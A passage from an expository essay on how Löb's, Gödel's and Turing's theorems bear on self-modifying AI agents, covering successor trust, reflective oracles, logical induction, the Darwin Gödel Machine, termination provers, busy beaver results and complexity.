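The problem arises even when the successor is the same machine. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that an agent considering whether to modify itself cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. An agent that leaves its code unchanged has the same difficulty proving that its actions tomorrow will be safe.

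### Trust that runs out

F cannot vouch for itself, but a stronger system can vouch for it. Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic. F₁ contains F₀ and, for every property of numbers, an axiom that any number which F₀ proves to have the property does have it. (Code numbers can stand for valve adjustments.) F₂ adds the same kind of axioms about F₁. Three generations of agents can then use these systems in turn:

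| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that uses |
|---|---|---|
| First | F₂ | F₁ |
| Second | F₁ | F₀ |
| Third | F₀ | Only weaker systems |

The second agent can prove that the third acts only when F₀ proves the action safe. The second agent's extra axioms imply that such actions are safe, so it may build the third. The first agent can approve the second for the same reason. This approval covers the second agent's decision to build the third, because that decision is also an action that requires a proof. The third agent has no axioms implying that what Peano arithmetic proves is true, so it can approve only successors that use weaker arithmetic or whose safety doesn't depend on their proofs.

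Starting with F₁₀₀ allows only a hundred handovers. Starting with an infinite ordinal also allows only finitely many, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, an agent that used a system F_ω, which justifies trust in every F with a finite number, would have to choose one of those numbers for its successor, and each later handover would lower it.

The agents also become worse at mathematics. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers, many of which grow enormously at first, all eventually reach zero. The theorem is provable in F₁ but not in F₀, so the second agent can prove it but its successor cannot.

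Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line of agents forever while keeping every agent's system at or above a chosen strength. One uses systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which implies that whatever the next one proves is true. In the simplest version, adding one to each index turns any proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁. S₀ therefore also implies that whatever S₀ proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

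To prevent this, they let Sₙ trust the next system only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. S₀ can check this for any particular n, so each handover works, but it cannot prove it for all n at once, which the argument about shifting indexes would require. However, S₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematicians believe this, which makes it a strange thing to build into an agent for safety.

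The other construction adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If κ is above zero, any statement the system proves is true when κ − 1 replaces κ. A successor's proof that an action is safe for κ steps then assures its maker of κ − 1 safe steps. From outside the system, we can see that κ could be as large as we like, so the assurance never has to run out. The agent cannot prove that κ is above zero, and it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that used the system to make decisions.

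### Agents with limited time and memory

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length, and in principle this lets them avoid the difficulty. For any fixed limit, F can prove that if an adjustment has a safety proof within the limit, then it is safe. The proof checks every candidate up to that length. It either finds a safety proof, which establishes that the adjustment is safe, or confirms that there is none, in which case the conditional holds trivially. But this takes at least as much work as the successor's own search, so an agent would want a short general argument instead.

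*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources, so the effect does not depend on infinite computing power. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough with k. Suppose F proves, for all large k, that P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then F proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k.

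Critch used the theorem to show how two programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs can read each other's code. Each searches for a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. They can cooperate even though each program's choice seems to depend on the other choosing first.

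Let P(k) be the statement that both programs cooperate. If F has a proof of P(k) that is well under k characters long, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. A short proof of P(k) would therefore make P(k) true, and we can prove this for all large k in one argument. By Critch's theorem, F proves P(k) for large k, and the programs cooperate. Earlier schemes relied on programs checking that their opponents had identical code, so a trivial difference could prevent cooperation. Critch's programs can cooperate with others that work differently.

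The same theorem thus prevents an agent from giving general approval to its successor's proofs, but lets two programs rely on each other. When two programs cooperate, a proof can make its own conclusion true because the programs act on it, whereas proving that a valve adjustment is safe does not make the adjustment safe.

### Reflective oracles

Some researchers avoid the obstacle by predicting what a successor will probably do instead of asking whether its theorems are true. But an agent that predicts another agent like itself can enter an endless regress in which each simulates the other. AIXI avoids this only because its mixture excludes environments that contain a second AIXI.

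Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with the regress. Programs can query such an oracle about any program, including those that toss coins or use the oracle itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) define the oracle's answers using a probability q for each possible output. When asked whether a program gives that output with probability above p, the oracle answers "yes" if p is below q and "no" if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random. When the program always gives an output, q is the true probability.

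The diagonal argument fails if the oracle can answer some questions at random. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output A with probability above one half, then output B if the answer is "yes" and A if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would make the program output B, and always answering "no" would make it output A, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs A with probability exactly one half. This equals the threshold in the question, so the oracle's definition allows a random answer.

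*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. We could ask a reflective oracle about a program that runs some computation and outputs A if the computation stops. But if the computation never stops, the definition lets the oracle assign the missing output any probability, so it may answer as if the program output A. The paper also proves that no reflective oracle is computable but that at least one is limit-computable.

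Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. The problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, if a player thinks the opponents might use any of them, a best strategy for that player is also in the class. With the oracle, the class can contain every computable strategy as well as the best responses to mixtures of them. They prove that some limit-computable strategies learn to play almost optimally against one another in any computable game, even if the players do not know which game they are playing. For any margin ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The players use Thompson sampling, in which they choose a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and then act as if it were true.

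The oracle lets an agent reason consistently about others as capable as itself, which would include a successor of equal power. It does not give exact answers at the threshold, and a computer can only approximate it. It is also of little use to an agent that requires proof, because it indicates how a program is likely to behave and does not certify any formal system.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

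*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day as another program lists new theorems. The paper treats each probability as a price. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same group, describes it as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited possible losses makes unlimited profits from its prices.

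Suppose a tenth of the digits of π at certain very distant positions are 7s, and no fast program can predict which. If the algorithm kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could sell them and profit without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents long before anyone can calculate the digits.

A logical inductor also prices statements about its own prices. For each day, one such statement is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price stayed clearly below 50 cents, these sentences would be true and traders would profit by buying them; if it stayed clearly above, they would be false and traders would profit by selling them. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle answers at random.

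Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. If the algorithm now prices a statement on the condition that its later price will be above 80 cents, that conditional price will eventually be about 80 cents or more. This is a probabilistic substitute for the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, so errors may still be large when an agent has to approve a successor. The guarantees also concern later stages of the same algorithm, not a successor with a new design. The algorithm is far too slow to use because it searches by brute force for prices that a growing list of traders cannot exploit.

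Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Following this observation, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility. It examines when a set of properties "tiles", meaning that an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The agents use updateless decision theory, so they evaluate actions from the point of view they had before observing anything.

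In one version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification then has the same value as a plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance with one enormous calculation, so no stage of the agent has to trust another.

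Another version chooses each response separately, which creates a coordination problem. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, red is the better choice now, even though pressing green both times would earn more. To prove that this agent will not modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such problems do not occur. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and develop a more detailed alternative. They acknowledge that theorems of this kind are still a long way from yielding much practical advice.

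### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to *2006* (2007), his short history of AI, the original software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a measure of utility such as expected future reward. A proof searcher generates pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that switching to the program would raise utility.

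The proof must show that switching now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal and holds that the machine cannot get stuck with a change that only looks good for the moment. But each rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms. If they describe the world wrongly, the machine may validly prove that it should make a harmful change. By Gödel's theorem, there may also be useful changes whose benefits cannot be proved from the axioms, and Schmidhuber claims that the machine can remove slowdowns only on the condition that the usefulness of doing so "is provable at all".

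Löb's theorem adds a difficulty when the new version will go on rewriting itself. To prove that the new version's future actions will be beneficial, the machine may need to assume that any rewrite the new version proves useful really is useful. If both versions use the same axioms, the machine cannot justify this assumption, just as the plant's agent could not. It can still approve a change whose benefit does not depend on the assumption, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that provably gives the same results.

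Proof is also impractical for most changes to modern AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a coding agent built on a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and it may confuse the agent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a small program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. The chosen agent examines logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

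The underlying language models stay fixed, so the system changes only the tools and procedures around them. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the code changes. It also attempted the SWE-bench problems, while o3-mini attempted those in Polyglot. The best agents improved as follows:

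| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 problems used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all problems | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

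The evolved agents could view and edit parts of files instead of whole ones, make several attempts at a problem, and use a model to choose the best attempt. These improvements carried over to other models and problems, so they were not just ways to pass one test. But picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate progress, and the gain on Polyglot was 24 percentage points on the problems used for selection but 16.5 on the full set.

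Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the archive allowed the line that led to the best agent to continue after two drops in score.

The tests measure how well an agent solves programming problems, but the system also needs agents that produce good successors. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at the first will be better at the second, since it modifies itself by programming. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that an agent's test score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Their system estimates that potential from the performance of the agent's descendants,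 as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. This provides evidence about a whole line of successors, but only about those already built and tested.

### Guarantees that survive self-modification

Today's trained AI systems act without a proof, so they do not face Löb's obstacle in the form that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. Hibbard pointed out in 2014 that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. He also argued that proofs about the environment rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. His argument holds for the chemical plant, where a proof that an adjustment is safe depends on a model of the plant. It applies less to claims about what a program's code will do, which are mathematical apart from their assumptions about the hardware.

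The obstacle returns when a guarantee must hold through every later self-modification. Testing gives weaker assurance as changes accumulate. If each change independently has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after a thousand changes is about 63%. Proofs could avoid this accumulation, but a system that uses proofs to approve successors that also rely on proofs has to deal with Löb's theorem.

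Designers can keep such a guarantee by fixing part of the system. Suppose that every version of the plant's agent must send its adjustments through the same small proof checker, and may install only successors that provably do the same. A version can establish this by examining a successor's code, without assuming that F is sound. The designers, who do assume that F is sound, can conclude that every adjustment by every version will be safe. They need a stronger system than F to reach this conclusion, but they reach it only once, from outside the agent, so there is no countdown.

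This means the agent can never replace its checker or adopt stronger axioms, though it can improve everything else, including how it searches for proofs. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite. Zhang and colleagues mention that a self-improving system could have an unmodifiable part that evaluates and can halt the rest. Their own system cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and selects agents, but they leave making it modifiable to future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can already edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. A guarantee for such a system would have to rest on some other part that it cannot change.

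## The objection that the theorems are irrelevant to practical design

Löb's theorem constrains an agent that approves its successors by proof, but hardly anyone builds such agents. Many people who work with computers would say that all these theorems have just as little bearing on practice. The computer scientist John Sowa (2024) wrote on a mailing list that "for all practical purposes, Gödel's theorem is irrelevant." He was replying to a correspondent who thought Gödel had proved a perfect logic machine impossible.

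Claims like the correspondent's still appear. *Gödel and the logical limits of AI*, a 2026 editorial in the Indian Express, suggests that incompleteness may limit even superintelligent AI, on the grounds that the probability and statistics behind language models are formal systems. This doesn't follow, because a program can use probability theory without its outputs being theorems of that theory. Weather forecasts, for example, are calculated using probability theory but aren't theorems of it.

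The irrelevance objection combines four claims that need different evidence. The first is that real computers are finite, so whether they halt is decidable in principle. The second is that designers care about typical cases rather than all the cases the theorems cover. The third is that undecidable statements hardly ever come up. The fourth is that AI needs good answers, even if they aren't certain.

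### Finite memory

A computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A machine with N possible states therefore halts within N steps or never halts, so running it for N steps shows whether it halts. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out this test, because his machines have unlimited tape.

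The test is useless in practice. Fifteen bytes of memory have 2¹²⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 42 billion years to go through them, three times the age of the universe. One kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

Most programs stop or start repeating long before they visit every state, but some don't. A program that counts from zero to the largest number its memory can hold visits nearly all of them. We know it will stop because the number rises on each pass and has a maximum. That reasoning would also work on a machine with unlimited tape, so finite memory isn't what makes it easy to tell that the counter stops.

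A version of Turing's argument also applies to finite machines. Suppose a tester correctly judges every program that runs in n bits of memory. If the tester, the extra lines of `contrary` and a copy of their combined text all fitted into n bits, `contrary` would be one of the programs the tester has to judge, and it would do the opposite of the tester's verdict. So a tester that correctly judges every program a computer can run generally needs more memory than the computer has. Panigrahy and Sharan's result is similar, with running time in place of memory.

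### Almost all programs

The claim about typical cases has a mathematical version. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that a fast algorithm settles halting for almost all Turing machines of a certain kind. The share of n-state machines that it settles approaches 100% as n grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls such problems "almost decidable".

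These machines start with the head at the left end of the tape. A machine that tries to move left from there falls off the tape and stops working, which Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count as halting. Their algorithm runs a machine for at most n steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off before it repeats a state.

This nearly always works because a machine whose table of instructions is filled in at random moves its head at random. Half of all machines move left at the first step and immediately fall off the end of the tape. When there are many states, the rest almost always enter a state they haven't used before, where the instruction is as likely to move the head left as right. About five-eighths of machines have fallen off after three steps, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk of this kind eventually reaches the end with probability 1.

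The algorithm succeeds because almost all of these machines crash before they do anything interesting. The argument fails for another standard model, in which the tape is endless in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the result holds there. For every model, they could settle whether about 13.5% of machines (1/e²) halt, namely those with no halt instruction in their tables. They also point out that most strings of text are not valid C++ programs. If we counted invalid strings as programs that do nothing, almost every C++ program would be trivial to judge.

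In some programming languages, the undecided share cannot shrink to zero. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) considers the question for what it calls optimal machines. One example is a language of 0s and 1s that can run any program from any other language once we put a suitable fixed prefix in front of it. Let T be a tester that always finishes, may answer "don't know", and is otherwise right. Suppose that T leaves fewer than one in 2ᶜ of the n-bit programs undecided. Then we could write a program that works like this:

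1. Read a number k, which is how many of the undecided n-bit programs halt. Since k is below 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ, it fits into n − c bits.
2. Run the undecided programs side by side until k of them have halted. Together with T's verdicts, this identifies every n-bit program that halts.
3. Collect the outputs of all those programs, and print the first string that is not among them.

Let c be the length in bits of the instructions for these steps, including T itself. With k added, the whole program is n bits long, and it prints a string that no n-bit program prints. This is a contradiction, so T must leave at least one in 2ᶜ programs undecided at every length n above c.

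The guaranteed share is tiny because c is larger than the length of T. For a tester 10,000 bits long, the share is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

The two results differ because a long random program is more likely to contain a given routine in one model than in the other. In the language with prefixes, one program in 2ᶜ starts with any given c-bit routine, however long the programs are. In Hamkins and Miasnikov's model, the chance that a random table contains a given routine falls towards zero as the number of states grows. The random programs in both models are unlike those an AGI would write or examine, because software is not written at random.

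### Programs that people write

Engineers have built tools, called termination provers, that try to establish whether real programs always stop. One common method is to look for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever. In this loop, with x a whole number, the quantity is x itself:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
```

Nobody has found such a quantity for the next loop:

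```
while n > 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The Collatz conjecture is that this loop stops for every whole number n. It has stopped for every number that anyone has tried, but there is no proof.

The International Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests termination provers every year. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, used the 2,328 C programs from its 2025 termination category. About 66% of them stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The competition scores each verdict as follows:

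| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

A witness describes an infinite run in a form that another program can check. Perfect answers would earn about 3,850 points if every program counted equally, but the competition gives equal weight to four groups of programs.

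The prover PROTON won in 2025, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE. The same three finished in the same order the following year (SV-COMP 2026). Sultan and colleagues also gave the 2025 programs to language models. They ran each model 20 times per program, drew ten runs at random, and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers among the ten agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, both between PROTON and UAutomizer. GPT-5's runs disagreed on only about 3% of the programs. The models used more computation than the provers, and the scores do not account for this difference.

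These results support the claim that typical cases are manageable, but the competition includes only programs whose correct answer is known. That excludes programs nobody can judge, such as the Collatz loop. The models also did worse on longer programs.

### Busy beavers

The busy beaver numbers show how small a hard program can be. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take when started on a blank tape. No algorithm computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could solve the halting problem for blank tapes by running any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt.

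The first four values of the busy beaver function, BB, are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, described the four-state case as "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady solved it twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove BB(5) to be 47,176,870, the running time of a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the year before. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that BB(5) has this value.

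*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, but leaving out those that duplicate others reduces the number to 181,385,789. A series of programs called deciders then tries to determine whether each remaining machine halts. Most of the deciders search for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt.

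The deciders settled all but 13 machines, about one in 14 million. Each of those 13 needed its own proof that it never halts, and one of these proofs is almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

With six states, the difficulty is of another kind. In June 2024 researchers found a six-state machine, now known as Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to simple arithmetic on a pair of numbers. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give the rules, which start from the pair (0, 4):

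- If the second number is even, say 2b, then (a, 2b) becomes (a + 2, 3b + 2).
- If the second number is odd, say 2b + 1, and a is above 0, then (a, 2b + 1) becomes (a − 1, 3b + 3).
- If the second number is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The sequence begins (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36), (7, 56), (9, 86), (11, 131), (10, 198). The first number goes up by 2 when the second is even and down by 1 when it is odd, so Antihydra halts only if odd numbers come up far more often than even ones. If odd and even were as random as coin tosses, the machine would have about a 0.3% chance of ever halting once the first number had reached 11, and less as that number grew. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* classes the machine as "probviously" non-halting, a joking term for conclusions that rest on probabilistic arguments like this one. But the numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved whether the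 machine halts. John Conway showed in 1972 that a general class of problems like Collatz's is undecidable, but the answer for Antihydra may still be provable.

The value of BB(6) is unknown. In 2022 the best lower bound was more than a tower of fifteen 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below it. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that the universe has too few atoms to write out such a number at one digit per atom. In June 2025 an anonymous contributor called mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of 11 million 10s, and nine days later found one that runs far longer.

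On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 six-state machines that nobody had proved to halt or run forever, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) gives 1,214 for the end of February, also counting equivalent machines as one. AI systems now do part of this work. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system around Google's Gemini models that runs a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, proposes rules like Antihydra's, and proves them in Lean. It found and proved exact rules for eleven six-state machines with no published analysis. Whether those eleven halt is still unknown, but the question is now a precise one in arithmetic for each.

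So a program can fit on one line and still leave everyone who has studied it unable to tell whether it halts. Such programs are rare. Of the about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ six-state machines, fewer than one in a billion is unsettled, even counting every renamed copy. Mathematicians found the unsettled ones by using software to go through every machine in search of difficult cases. An AI that works on ordinary software will seldom meet anything like Antihydra, but an AI mathematician often will, because people will give it the problems they couldn't solve.

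### Statements that standard axioms cannot settle

Someone may yet find a short proof that settles whether Antihydra halts. For some other machines, we know that the standard axioms of set theory, ZF, cannot settle the question. Such a machine typically searches for a ZF proof of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the search never ends.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed the first explicit machine whose halting ZF cannot settle. It relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof, but later machines avoid this. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records how quickly the size has fallen, and these are some of its entries:

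| Date | States |
|---|---|
| May 2016 (Yedidia and Aaronson) | 7,910 |
| May 2016 (Stefan O'Rear) | 748 |
| July 2024 | 643 |
| August 2025 | 432 |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 |

Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to write a formal proof in Rocq (formerly Coq). ZF cannot prove the value of BB(215). If it could, it could also prove that the machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never halts, which ZF cannot prove.

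The smallest Turing machine whose halting ZF cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asks whether ZF is already unable to determine the value of BB(20), and Blanchard and colleagues report that he conjectures it is. After the new lower bound on BB(6), he wrote in the comments on his post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should revise his guess downwards.

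The 215-state machine poses no problem for practical work, because anyone who trusts ZF already knows that it never halts. But Sowa goes further, claiming that only professional logicians who have studied Gödel's proof can state an undecidable proposition, and that no logician had found one in the fifty years before Gödel. This is wrong. Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis in 1878, long before anyone knew the usual axioms cannot settle it. Cosma Shalizi's essay *Gödel's Theorem* made a similar mistake, stating that nobody knew any particular unprovable sentence of Peano arithmetic. Shalizi corrected it in 2005 after a reader pointed out Goodstein's theorem, which involves no self-reference.

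Sowa has better evidence from Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements that a computer can reason with. Its founder, Doug Lenat, said that in more than a thousand person-years of work, nobody had written an undecidable statement. That is plausible for statements about everyday life, which rarely involve complicated arithmetic. But undecidable statements are easy to miss. A program searching for a proof of one never stops, and its users can't distinguish this from a search for a very long proof, so Lenat could only report that nobody had noticed an undecidable statement.

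Sowa also criticises the designers of OWL, a language for describing concepts and their relations on the web, for restricting what people can express in it to avoid undecidability. He thinks the restrictions made the language more complicated and harder to learn. He may be right, but his example shows that the theorems influenced the design of a real AI technology. The restrictions also let a program answer, in principle, every question about what follows from a description. Turing proved that no program can do this for unrestricted first-order logic.

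### Good answers instead of certain ones

Much of what people want from an AI, such as a translation or a medical opinion, comes without a proof. A system that is right 99% of the time may be all they need. Turing's theorem does not rule out a halting tester that gives the right answer for 99%, or even 99.99%, of the programs people bring to it.

How sure a system must be before it answers depends on the penalty for a mistake. Under SV-COMP's scoring, one wrong "terminates" cancels out sixteen correct ones, so giving that answer raises the expected score only if it has at least a 94% chance of being right. Abstaining therefore helps weaker models a lot. When Sultan and colleagues required ten runs to agree instead of using single answers, the open model Qwen3-32B's score rose from 225 to 2,895, and GPT-4o's rose from −5,145 to 546.

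GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but that is less useful to users who also need a reason they can check. When it correctly judged that a program could run forever, the witness it gave as proof passed the check only 41% of the time. Most of the failed witnesses had the right format but did not describe a real infinite run.

For some quantities, a rough answer is as impossible to compute as an exact one. A program that computed an upper limit on BB(n) for every n, however generous, would solve the halting problem, just as a program that computed the exact values would. This affects how designers decide how long a search should run before it gives up. They choose time limits from experience, and no general formula can guarantee that waiting longer would be pointless. One of the 13 exceptional five-state machines runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern.

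### Relativity and speed limits

The objection also comes as an analogy: using Gödel or Turing to design an AGI is like using relativity to choose a speed limit for cars. Relativity does apply to cars. A clock moving at speed v runs slow by a fraction of about

v² / 2c²,

where c is the speed of light. At 120 km/h this is about 6 parts in 10¹⁵, so the clock in a car loses some 22 trillionths of a second in an hour's drive. No traffic engineer needs to allow for that. The formula itself shows that it is safe to ignore relativity, because anyone can put in a speed and see how large the error would be.

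Computability theory has no equivalent of the ratio v/c, which engineers can use to judge when relativity is negligible. Program length is not a reliable guide, since nobody has determined whether some six-state Turing machines halt, while the seL4 team verified thousands of lines of C. Legg's threshold, past which no proof can identify a general predictor, applies only if the predictor must learn every sequence up to some complexity. A computable upper bound on how long a program of a given length can run before halting would provide such a measure, but the busy beaver argument shows that no such bound exists.

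The nearest substitute we can measure is the share of cases that a cautious system leaves unanswered. For five-state machines and the collaboration's deciders, it was 13 in 181 million. For GPT-5 on the SV-COMP programs, it was about 3%, though GPT-5 also made some errors. If the share is small enough for the purpose, a designer can ignore the theorems. But unlike the relativistic correction for a car, which is the same whoever is driving, this measurement is reliable only for cases from the same source. It can fail completely if an opponent starts choosing the cases or users begin to ask about open problems.

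Relativity can matter even at speeds far below that of light. Navigation satellites travel at about 3.9 km/s, which slows their clocks by less than one part in ten billion, or about 7 microseconds a day. The weaker gravity at their height makes the clocks gain about 45 microseconds a day, leaving a net gain of 38. Light travels 11 kilometres in that time, so without corrections the system would soon be useless for finding a street. Engineers have to correct for these effects because satellite navigation needs clocks accurate to billionths of a second.

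The theorems would matter in practice for an AI task that allows no wrong or missing answers. An app store that promised to accept every harmless program and reject every harmful one would be attempting something the containment theorem shows to be impossible. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for an agent that must prove its successors safe. In the forum discussion *Does Gödel's incompleteness theorem apply to AGI safety?*, one reply calls incompleteness "an issue, but not an insurmountable one", even for someone who treats an AGI as pure mathematics and insists on proving everything. That seems about right for these tasks, since a designer can usually relax the requirement. Training a language model or steering a car has no such requirement.

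The analogy with relativity is least accurate about what engineers do once the theory matters. Engineers can use relativity to calculate the exact correction and build it into the satellite system. No similar correction can make up for the lack of a halting tester. Computability theory shows that no program can meet that specification, so designers have to choose a different one, for example by allowing "unknown" as an answer, setting a time limit or restricting the language.

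Mun Kim (1995), in *Irrelevance and relevance of Gödel's theorems to artificial intelligence*, argues that Gödel's results do not establish whether AI is possible, but that they have shed significant light on how the field develops and will continue to do so. The failure of Lucas's argument supports the first claim. Termination provers illustrate the second, although they owe more to Turing than to Gödel. Their designers know that no prover can decide for every program whether it halts, so they let it answer "unknown" and work on making that answer rare.

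## Whether limits on feasible computation constrain AI more

A termination prover that may answer "unknown" avoids the limit set by Turing's theorem, but it still has to finish within a time its users will accept. Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, usually time or memory, grow with the size of the problem. These resource demands matter even when the machine is finite and the question decidable, so some people who set undecidability aside expect complexity to be the real limit on AI.

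### Polynomial and exponential growth

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The table compares n³ steps with 2ⁿ steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 125 millionths of a second | 13 days |
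| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

On a computer a thousand times faster, the n³ algorithm could handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle inputs only about ten bits longer.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check the evidence for a "yes". One example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the statements in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds a working assignment whenever one exists. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-hard.

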